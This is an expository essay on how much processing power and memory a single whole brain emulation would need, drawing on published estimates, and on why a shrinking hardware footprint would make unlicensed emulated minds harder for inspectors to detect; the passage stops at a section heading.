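# The Shrinking Hardware Footprint of a Single Emulated Mind

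## What an emulated mind's hardware footprint is and why it bears on detection

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a model of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to record which of its cells connect to which, then combine the scan with measurements of how those cells behave. An accurate enough model would have the memories of the person whose brain it copied and react to new events as that person would. No one has built such a model for a human or any other mammal.

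Several writers have worked out what a society with emulated minds might look like, and some of them suggest a legal limit on copying those minds. An emulated mind has no body, but inspectors enforcing the limit could look for the computer it runs on, since a large computer draws power, gives off heat and takes up a room. How easily they could find an unlicensed mind therefore depends on how much hardware one mind needs and how long that amount stays large.

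### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, though the two words mean much the same in everyday use. The distinction follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it gets the same inputs, whatever its internal steps. An emulation does so because it goes through the same internal causal steps as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail.

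A large language model (a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text) trained on one person's diary can pick up the author's style and opinions very well. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain, and the model fills the gaps with whatever is statistically likely. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a memory of it. An emulation would either retrieve the actual memory or report that it had none.

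A program that only imitates a person's outputs can be as small as its builders manage to make it. An emulation has to account for every neuron and connection, so its size depends on the brain and on the level of detail. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. The simplest models treat each neuron as a point with a voltage, more detailed ones divide it into compartments, and in principle a model could go down to individual molecules. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a plain-language companion to the 2025 report, sets a fairly high minimum for a biologically faithful emulation. It includes a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, multi-compartment neuron models, connections that grow and disappear, the chemical signals that modulate whole circuits, and a virtual body. By that standard, no existing brain model is fully accurate, not even the models of a worm with about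 300 neurons.

The data needed to emulate a human brain are missing too. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped finely enough to see individual connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, of which Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 neurons that people have fully checked for tracing errors. Supercomputers have run networks of roughly human size, but those runs were feasibility tests of the machines and software and did not model any actual person's synapses.

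### The hardware that one mind takes

Neurons are brain cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike affects other neurons through connections called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A computer running such a network stores a few numbers for each neuron, such as its voltage, and for each synapse, such as its strength. It then repeats a cycle in which it adds up the signals arriving at each neuron, works out which neurons spike, sends those spikes to their targets, and adjusts any synapses that have changed.

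The arithmetic in that cycle requires processing speed, which engineers usually measure in FLOP/s, or floating point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second. Storing the numbers requires memory, measured in bytes. Reading and writing them requires memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can move to and from its memory. If the network is spread over many chips, the spikes that cross between chips also load the links connecting them. The whole machine draws electrical power, measured in watts, and nearly all of it becomes heat. For scale, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and draws 700 watts.

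The per-mind footprint is the processing, memory, data movement, power and physical space that one emulated mind needs to run at a stated speed. The definition has to include speed because an operator need not run a mind in real time, where one simulated second takes one second on the clock. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy of emulations, estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Someone short of hardware could then run a mind at a tenth of real time on about a tenth of the processing. The mind's state would still take up the same number of bytes, though a slow run could keep them in cheaper, slower storage.

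Any of these quantities can run out first. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron, which comes to around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for the whole brain. A single top graphics processor (GPU) of 2025 can do the arithmetic fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the mouse would need between four and seven of them for memory alone. For mammal-sized brains generally, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power. In a human-scale test that Schons describes, the links between GPUs kept the model running far slower than real time. A forecast that counts only FLOP/s is therefore likely to predict too early a date for the first mind on a laptop.

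### Why a society might cap running copies

The case for a cap starts with how easy it is to copy an em. In Hanson's account, anyone with blank hardware and access to an existing em could make a second em with the same memories, whose life then diverges from the first's. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the same point about conscious or reasoning machine minds in general, including emulations. Such minds can be copied exactly and quickly as long as there is hardware, and people can keep building hardware as long as the minds' work pays for it. Their population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

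In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected fast, cheap replication to push wages down. His later book estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs as ems, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. He told Gizmodo that an em's wage would be the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. With a million copies of one trained worker, training would add almost nothing to each copy's wage.

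Humans might not be able to live on such a wage. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a state paid everyone a basic income, fast-multiplying minds with an equal claim to it would soon exhaust the budget. An equal stipend would fall towards what a digital mind needs to subsist, which is less than a human needs. If the state instead spent the money wherever it did the most good, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

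Voting has a similar problem, since whoever can afford the most copies could win an election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Hanson agrees that one vote per em works badly. He thinks votes weighted by speed would be feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring.

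Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that restricting reproduction would infringe a liberty that most people value. They ask whether people would accept the same rule for humans who had the same powers. If anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would probably limit the rate. Prospective parents might have to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or a government might issue reproductive permits under a quota. For duplicates of an adult, the creator might have to share one vote with all the copies. Of these measures, only the quota is strictly a cap; the bond makes copying expensive, and vote-sharing removes one motive for it.

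A cap also requires a unit to count. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that individual AI systems are hard to tell apart when someone can transmit, clone or fork them, and when they aren't tied to a single machine. Emulations raise the same problem. A mind file, the stored data from which a particular emulated mind can run, might sit in a hundred archives without running in any of them. Counting running copies avoids this problem and ties the count to hardware in use.

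The remaining reason concerns the minds themselves. Bostrom and Shulman observe that firms and states, which lack the instincts that usually protect children, may create minds, so they want regulation to prevent lives that would not be good enough. They add that someone could create, imprison, copy or kill a digital mind entirely inside a computer without anyone outside knowing. They therefore conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned computers, though they offer all their propositions tentatively. This concern explains why anybody would search for a single mind, since holding even one person captive is a grave wrong, while one extra worker does not move wages and one extra vote seldom decides an election.

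A cap on reproduction may itself encourage such captivity. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, supposes that an em costs $10 a year to run while the cap keeps the market wage at $100. Anyone who secretly runs a stolen copy then keeps the $90 difference. The post compares this with Russian serfdom, which the economist Paul Krugman says arose when labour became scarce and free workers would have commanded high wages. It proposes letting wages fall to near subsistence, so that enslaving an em gains its owner almost nothing.

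The dollar figures are only illustrative, but the mechanism is sound, and the temptation grows as hardware gets cheaper, for example if the running cost falls to $1 while the cap holds the wage at $100. The remedy is less convincing. It gives up the cap's aims for wages, votes and public support, and it deters only captors who want money, not those who want a victim or cannot bear to let a dead relative go.

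### The argument in premises

Overcoming Bias also comes close to stating the problem of detection. Finding hidden ems might be very hard, according to the post, short of continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer able to run one. How many objects that is depends on the per-mind footprint. While one mind needs a hall of processors, the list of suspect places is short. Once it needs only a laptop, the list takes in most homes and offices. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

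1. Running one emulated mind at a given speed takes a finite amount of hardware.
2. That amount falls over time relative to the hardware in an ordinary device.
3. Inspection finds large installations more reliably than small ones.
4. Therefore a single unlicensed mind becomes harder to find by its hardware as time passes, and hardest when it fits in a laptop.

Two kinds of evidence test the claim about a finite amount of hardware: estimates built up from the biology (how many synapses there are, how often they act, and how many operations each event takes) and measurements from brain simulations that people have run. The estimates depend on a level of detail that nobody has settled, and Schons, who gives between 1 and 100 kilobytes for a neuron with its synapses, calls the requirements open-ended. The measurements show how much hardware it takes to run a network of a certain size, but a mind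 would need the same amount only if that network includes everything a mind needs.

We can judge whether the footprint falls relative to ordinary devices from the historical record of chips, memory and software, and from the physical limits on each. Progress could stall for memory while continuing for processing. The footprint could also grow for a while if neuroscientists found that a faithful emulation must model more biological detail than they had assumed, because it would then need much more hardware.

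The claim about inspection rests on the physics of power and heat and on experience finding other kinds of hidden installations. An inspection method's detection threshold is the smallest installation it can reliably detect. Once a mind's hardware footprint drops below that threshold, the method can no longer reliably detect it.

The conclusion also assumes that inspection does not improve as fast as footprints shrink, because detection thresholds can fall too. Bostrom and Shulman describe changes that could make detection easier or harder. A digital inspector could search a private computer with full access, report only whether a crime was under way, and then discard its memory of everything else, which would remove much of the privacy objection. But wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. A digital inspector would also still have to know which computer to search,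 and that is harder to learn as footprints shrink.

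## How many operations per second one emulated brain needs

Estimates of the processing needed to model a human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. One H100 could handle the lowest with a thousandth of its capacity, and no conceivable data centre could handle the highest. The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about biology, and partly because some are for reproducing the brain's chemistry and others are for performing the same tasks as the brain. They also differ on how often a computer has to update each synapse.

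### The levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. For most levels, it estimates how many items the computer has to track, how many operations each update of an item takes, and how many updates per second the model needs. Multiplying these three numbers gives the required FLOP/s. The table shows six of the levels, and its last column converts each total into H100s running at full capacity.

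| Level of detail | Items to track | Updates per second | FLOP/s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections among 10^8 groups | 100 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections among 10^11 neurons | 1,000 | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10 billion |
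| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 1 million | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^28 |

A spiking network model tracks little more about each neuron than whether it fires. The electrophysiology level divides every neuron into about 10,000 compartments and tracks the voltage, ion concentrations and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane) in each one. The metabolome level adds about a hundred chemicals per compartment. Finer levels need more operations per second because they track more items and often require shorter time steps to capture small, fast processes.

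Sandberg and Bostrom call these numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and two of them don't match their inputs. The inputs for the spiking network (10^15 connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19, but the roadmap gives 10^18. An appendix also estimates 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a model in which each neuron has 10,000 compartments, using 1,200 operations per compartment. Those 1,200 operations simulate only one millisecond, so a full second requires 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which is within a factor of ten of the electrophysiology entry.

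The choice of level matters far more than these slips. Emulating a brain, or any other system, is feasible only if the system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning there is a level below which fine detail affects the larger behaviour only through a few summary quantities. Ordinary computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old games console from its stored bits without modelling the currents in its transistors.

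In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome, which would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two attendees thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others thought at least the first emulations might have to track proteins and how they assemble. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists, and even their consensus spans a factor of ten million.

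### Carlsmith's count of spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached much lower figures. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI systems might match human abilities, and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method starts from the signals that brain cells send one another. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes those signals, so a model that reproduces the signals accurately can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

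Most of the signals are spikes arriving at the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so the total depends on how often a spike reaches each one. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is almost certainly lower than the 100 that many older estimates assumed, because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the cortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings probably overstate the average. Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

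Each of those spikes needs at least one operation, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Eight bits of precision would probably be enough, since the studies Carlsmith cites estimate that a synapse's strength holds a few bits of information. His higher figure is 100 operations per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 operations for the rise and fade of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds and leaves some room for mechanisms not yet identified. One to 100 operations per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

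The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can add substantially to the total, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a neuron may need an update every millisecond whether or not any spikes arrive. A simple integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion currents that produce a spike, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, or roughly 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

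Adding the neurons therefore barely changes the top of Carlsmith's range. The bottom is harder to defend, because a total near 10^13 requires neuron models that need even less computation than integrate-and-fire ones, perhaps models that describe neurons only by their average firing rates and are updated less often.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover learning as well, and that the brain's other signalling processes would add much less. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He trained as a philosopher, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates. His figures assume a computer with enough memory and fast enough links to keep its processors busy.

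### Updating on every step or only on spikes

Much of the gap between the roadmap and Carlsmith comes from how they count updates. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, a time-based simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^18 updates a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which comes to 10^14 updates a second if the average neuron fires once a second. The time-based simulation makes 10,000 times as many updates, though both can represent the synapses equally well.

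The event-driven program can skip the steps between spikes because a synapse of fixed strength needs no computation until the next spike. Even when the synapse's effect fades gradually, the fading often follows a simple formula, so when the next spike arrives the program can calculate in a single step how much the effect has faded since the last one.

The roadmap's estimate for a spiking network assumes 10 operations for each of 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second, which comes to 10^19 FLOP/s. If each connection needed those 10 operations only when a spike arrived, at one spike a second, the synapses would need 10^16 FLOP/s. That would put the model within Carlsmith's range with the same biological detail.

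Updating a simulation only when neurons spike doesn't always save computation. The voltages and ion channels in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron change continuously, so a program generally has to update them at every time step. In a large 2009 simulation that Carlsmith describes, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons every millisecond and synapses only on spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in dense networks with a lot of spiking, the overhead of tracking so many events can cancel the benefit. Carlsmith also assumes that a synapse's strength stays constant between spikes. If it doesn't, he says, the total could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

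### Two models from the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulating a human brain "radically uncertain" and repeat the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which excludes simulation at the level of single molecules. They then estimate the computing requirements of two specific models.

The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage drifts back towards its resting value when no signals arrive. Each incoming spike produces a response that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex model gives each neuron five compartments, each described by the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity, which means they weaken as rapid firing uses up their transmitter and recover when the firing stops.

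Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a human brain with time-based updates would require a large cluster, but no larger than Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI built. Colossus peaks at about 10^20 FLOP/s, so their estimates for a human brain are at most roughly that high. Event-driven synapses lower the requirement by several orders of magnitude in both models.

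Scaling their mouse allowance of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron to 86 billion human neurons gives between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 30 to 300 H100s. This figure only suits a model with event-driven synapses, because even 4 million FLOP/s, spread over the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses of a typical neuron, leaves less than one operation per synapse for each 0.1-millisecond step. A direct count gives a similar answer for the more complex model. Five compartments per neuron, each needing 1,200 operations per millisecond, require about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s across 86 billion neurons, excluding synapses.

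That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are often enough. They also say that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. At 200 compartments, the direct count rises to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Neither model can form lasting new memories, because Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the long-term changes in synaptic strength that such memories depend on. They also leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits. If such a model worked perfectly in every other way, it would at best resemble a person with profound amnesia, who remembers the past up to the scan and nothing after it. It would fail the roadmap's standard for a human brain emulation, which includes the full human capacity to learn. The operation counts therefore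 don't cover everything needed for a mind that could hold a job for a month or get to know a new person.

The amount of computation that memory adds depends on the learning rule. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Because spikes trigger these changes, an event-driven program could handle them by also updating a neuron's incoming synapses whenever that neuron fires, which would perhaps double the number of updates. In more realistic rules, the changes depend on the calcium level inside the synapse, which keeps changing between spikes. If the program had to track that level step by step at every synapse, it would lose most of the efficiency it gained by being event-driven. Nobody yet knows which kind of rule a person's memory requires.

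### Estimates that bypass the synapses

Carlsmith checked his range with three other methods. One estimates the computation needed to match a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10^9 calculations a second, which scales to 10^14 for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes him as concluding that machines performing 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith gives these comparisons less weight than his count of spikes, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

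These comparisons are even weaker evidence about emulation. A program that matches the visual cortex at recognising faces is only a simulation of it, and need not contain anything that corresponds to the cortex's neurons.

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most around 10^22 bits a second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

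The limit applies to what the brain computes, and an inefficient model of the brain can easily exceed it. The roadmap's metabolome model needs 10^25 FLOP/s, a thousand times the limit. If the physical argument is right, most of those operations would simulate chemistry that has no separate effect on what the brain does. A model that needs fewer operations should then exist, but researchers would still have to find it.

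For the last method, AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, estimated how quickly the brain passes signals between neurons and compared this with how quickly computers follow links in a large network. Computers that match the brain on this measure tend to perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate but did not vet it.

### Matching a brain's abilities and emulating a person

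Carlsmith asks how much processing is enough to perform any task that a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving a hard mathematics problem. He defines a task entirely by its inputs and outputs, and considers a generic human brain. He explicitly leaves out consciousness, moral status and continuity with a particular person's identity. These omissions matter in a search for hidden minds, which concerns particular people, because a machine that could do all of a captive's work might still not be that person.

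Sandberg and Bostrom separate these goals in their criteria for success. A species-generic emulation behaves and learns as humans typically do. An individual emulation has activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also list continuity of personal identity as a criterion but set it aside as a philosophical question.

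In one respect, emulating a particular person needs no more processing than running a generic brain model. Two people's brains have about the same number of synapses, and a computer does the same arithmetic whichever synapse strengths it loads. The difference between a generic model and a particular person is mostly data, which takes up memory. So Carlsmith's count of spikes applies fairly well to emulation, as long as his simplified neurons and synapses are good enough.

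It is harder to judge whether simplified neurons are good enough to emulate a person than whether they are good enough to perform a task. Engineers building a system to do a brain's work can start with crude neurons and train the network until it performs well, which compensates for much of what the neurons get wrong. An emulator has to take the strengths of the synapses from a scan. If the simplified neurons respond to those strengths differently from the real ones, the errors spread through the network, and retraining it to behave sensibly could overwrite the memories the emulation was meant to preserve.

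At the 2007 workshop John Fiala, who proposed the scale of levels that Sandberg and Bostrom adapted, said that capturing an individual probably takes at least a spiking network, which is estimated to need 10^18 FLOP/s. Other attendees thought it would take electrophysiology, which raises the estimate to 10^22. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, as cited by Carlsmith, also gives a higher figure for an individual. Kurzweil scaled up models of what particular brain regions do to get estimates of 10^14 and 10^15 calculations a second, but gave an upper bound of 10^19 for simulating a personality. The higher figure allows 1,000 calculations per spike through a synapse, to cover interactions among a neuron's inputs. None of these figures is a measurement, but they suggest that 10^15 is optimistic for emulating a particular person, even if it is a fair central estimate for doing the work a person does.

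Because brain cells are noisy, no brain would behave identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count an emulation as successful if its behaviour stays within the range the original might have shown under the same noise. It has to be a plausible continuation of the person but need not predict every neural spike.

### How much biology the neurons need

The best-developed argument for higher figures is based on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Inputs that reach the same stretch of branch at the same time can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The neuron then behaves more like a small network than a point that adds up its inputs.

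In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. A network with seven layers, each with 128 channels, reproduced 94.6% of the variation in the modeled neuron's voltage. Carlsmith estimates that this network, and similar ones that other groups trained on retinal cells, need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. If all 10^11 neurons needed that much, the brain would need 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

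The experiment shows that a network of that size is enough, but not that the neuron needs one. The target was itself a model, and its inputs were random. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) worked with a model of another type of cortical neuron and gave it inputs resembling those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with more than 90% accuracy by treating the entire dendritic tree as a single non-linear step, which takes almost no computation. Complex dendrites may therefore matter a lot for some cells or patterns of input and very little for others. Experimenters can't settle this yet because they can't record all the inputs of a single neuron at once.

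The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells, including glia, as neurons, and hundreds of neuropeptides (small signalling proteins that act as neuromodulators) alter how its circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues say that how neuropeptides contribute to the brain's information processing is still poorly understood. They linger and act slowly, however, so a model would not need to update them thousands of times a second. Leaving them out could ruin an emulation, but the main difficulty in including them would be measuring them, since they might add little to the operation count.

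One argument for lower figures is that the brain is noisy. At some synapses, an arriving spike has less than a one-in-ten chance of releasing any transmitter. A model can probably reproduce this by drawing a random number, though Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways. In a large simulation, Izhikevich and Edelman found that adding one spike among millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite far larger disturbances, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of every spike. Where only average firing rates matter, a model could use longer time steps and simpler neurons.

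Redundancy among neurons also suggests a lower number. If many neurons carry much the same signal, a program could replace the group with one unit and still perform the task. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire very rarely, and their synapses would need almost no computation in an event-driven simulation. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a low number stronger overall. They are weaker for emulation than he judges them to be, because merging similar neurons may leave a skill intact but still destroy the small differences between synapses that hold one person's memories.

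The experts Carlsmith consulted also disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from a simple model that has had some success and want evidence that it needs more detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence that any of it can be left out. The roundworm *C. elegans* hasn't settled the question, even though it has only roughly 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told him that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. But the wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the connections, so the models may fail because of missing data, and their failure is little evidence of how detailed simulated neurons have to be.

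A reasonable working figure for emulating a person is about 10^18 FLOP/s. This is the roadmap's printed value for a spiking network, and about twice the computation needed for the five-compartment neurons, which leaves some room for learning. It could be a thousand times too high if point neurons and event-driven synapses are enough, or 10,000 times too low if faithful emulation needs full electrophysiology. One mind would need about 1,000 H100s at 10^18 FLOP/s, drawing 700 kilowatts for the chips alone, but only one H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s.

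If the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating its body and surroundings would add significantly to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed body needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. They call these requirements minuscule, which is true beside a brain that needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but the environment could need nearly half as much processing as a brain that needs 10^15. An operator who cared only about keeping the hardware small could use a crude environment, built with tools that have existed since the video games of the 2000s.

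## How much memory one mind needs, and how fast it must be read

A count of operations leaves out the hardware needed to store data and deliver it to the processor. In a brain emulation, most of that data records the strength and destination of each synapse. On current chips, storing it takes far more hardware than doing the arithmetic, provided that fairly simple neuron models are good enough.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought large computers would be able to hold a brain's full connectivity in working memory within the foreseeable future, and that reaching real-time speed was the more serious problem. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that published their roadmap, counted only processing, on the grounds that computers would very likely have enough storage. Processors have since improved much faster than memory, and Zanichelli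 and colleagues now consider memory the more serious problem.

### What the published estimates count

Zanichelli and colleagues write that the roadmap's storage estimates range from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The lower figure is about 600 terabytes, and the upper one is about two trillion times larger.

Most of that range probably comes from an arithmetic error. The upper figure assumes 10^11 neurons, each with 10,000 compartments, and 14 one-byte numbers per compartment. Those inputs multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The printed figure is exactly 10^11 times larger, as if the number of neurons had been counted twice. The lower figure assumes 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and roughly 50 bits per synapse, which comes to about 5 × 10^14 bits, a tenth of the printed value.

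The roadmap's estimates for each level of detail are more useful. A spiking network with 10^15 connections needs 8 petabytes, at 8 bytes per connection. Electrophysiology needs 10 petabytes, and the metabolome level needs 1,000. Going from a spiking network to electrophysiology raises the processing requirement 10,000-fold but the memory requirement by only a quarter, because the finer model stores a similar quantity of numbers but does more arithmetic on them, more often. Disagreement about how much biological detail an emulation needs therefore affects memory much less than processing, at least down to the level of individual chemicals.

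The roadmap also lists far smaller estimates. In 1986 Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about 2 bits a second while awake, which adds up to 1.5 × 10^9 bits over a lifetime, or less than 200 megabytes. This figure covers only what a person remembers. An emulation also has to store the network that does the remembering, and nobody knows how to rebuild that network from the memories.

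### A minimum for one mind

A reasonable minimum is enough memory to store the strengths of 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, and which neuron each one leads to.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and looked for pairs of synapses made by one axon (a neuron's output fibre) on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts synapses. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8%, while synapses in general varied in size by a factor of 60. At that precision, the range contains at least 26 distinguishable sizes, so recording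 the size of one synapse takes 4.7 bits.

This result rests on about 20 pairs from one region of the rat brain, and on inferring strength from size. However, the total barely depends on it, because addresses take up most of the memory. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, since 36 bits can distinguish only 69 billion. If synapses needed 10 bits of strength instead of 5, the emulation would need only 12% more memory.

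If each synapse takes 5 bits for its strength and 37 for its address, 10^14 synapses take 4.2 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 500 terabytes. Holding one mind would take the fast memory of about 6,000 H100s. Those chips would draw over 4 megawatts at full power, but less if they spent most of their time waiting.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the mind, a single H100 could do the arithmetic at the peak speed of its specialised matrix units. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that brain simulations cannot use those units and would get only 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s from each chip. At that speed, the arithmetic would need 15 chips, while the memory would need 6,000. El Capitan, a supercomputer with 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, has the peak processing speed for more than 1,700 such minds but the memory for only ten.

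Memory no longer determines the size of the machine if simulating the neurons takes much more computation. Six thousand H100s supply about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, so a mind that needed more would require extra chips for processing. The working figure of 10^18 FLOP/s is below this limit, but simulating full electrophysiology would take 10^22 FLOP/s, which is far above it.

### Why other estimates are larger

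The minimum leaves out details such as the delay before a signal arrives, the type of synapse, and its position on the dendrite. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits per synapse for such details and counts 170 trillion synapses, which gives 2 petabytes for a stored mind. The properties of the neurons add less than 1%. The raw images from the scan would take up about 10^21 bytes, but running the mind doesn't require them.

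A running mind also needs working space, particularly if it can learn. A synapse that changes with experience needs a record of its recent activity, which the post estimates roughly doubles the memory per synapse. The post puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes and the hardware at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. These figures don't match well, because 3 to 5 petabytes would fill about 38,000 to 63,000 H100s. The detailed accounting is in an appendix, and the post's author says Claude, an AI model, mostly wrote the appendices. The memory estimate is therefore a better guide than the chip count.

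Zanichelli and colleagues assume that each changing quantity takes 32 bits, as it often does in simulation software. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

Nowinski (2024) calculated the storage needed for a complete map of the brain's synapses in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. His fullest record takes 46 bytes per synapse because it identifies the neuron and the contact point on each side and gives their positions and sizes. Most of this describes anatomy that a simulation of simple neurons would not use. The most compact record takes 9 bytes and identifies the receiving neuron and both contact points. It leaves out the sending neuron because a computer can store all the synapses from one neuron together and name that neuron once. The minimum estimate of 500 terabytes also assumes that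 synapses are grouped this way.

For 86 billion neurons, Nowinski's compact record needs 0.39 petabytes at 1,000 synapses per neuron and 3.87 petabytes at 10,000. The synapse count therefore matters as much as the size of each record. With 10^15 synapses, even the minimum design would need about 5 petabytes and 60,000 H100s.

### How far the addresses compress

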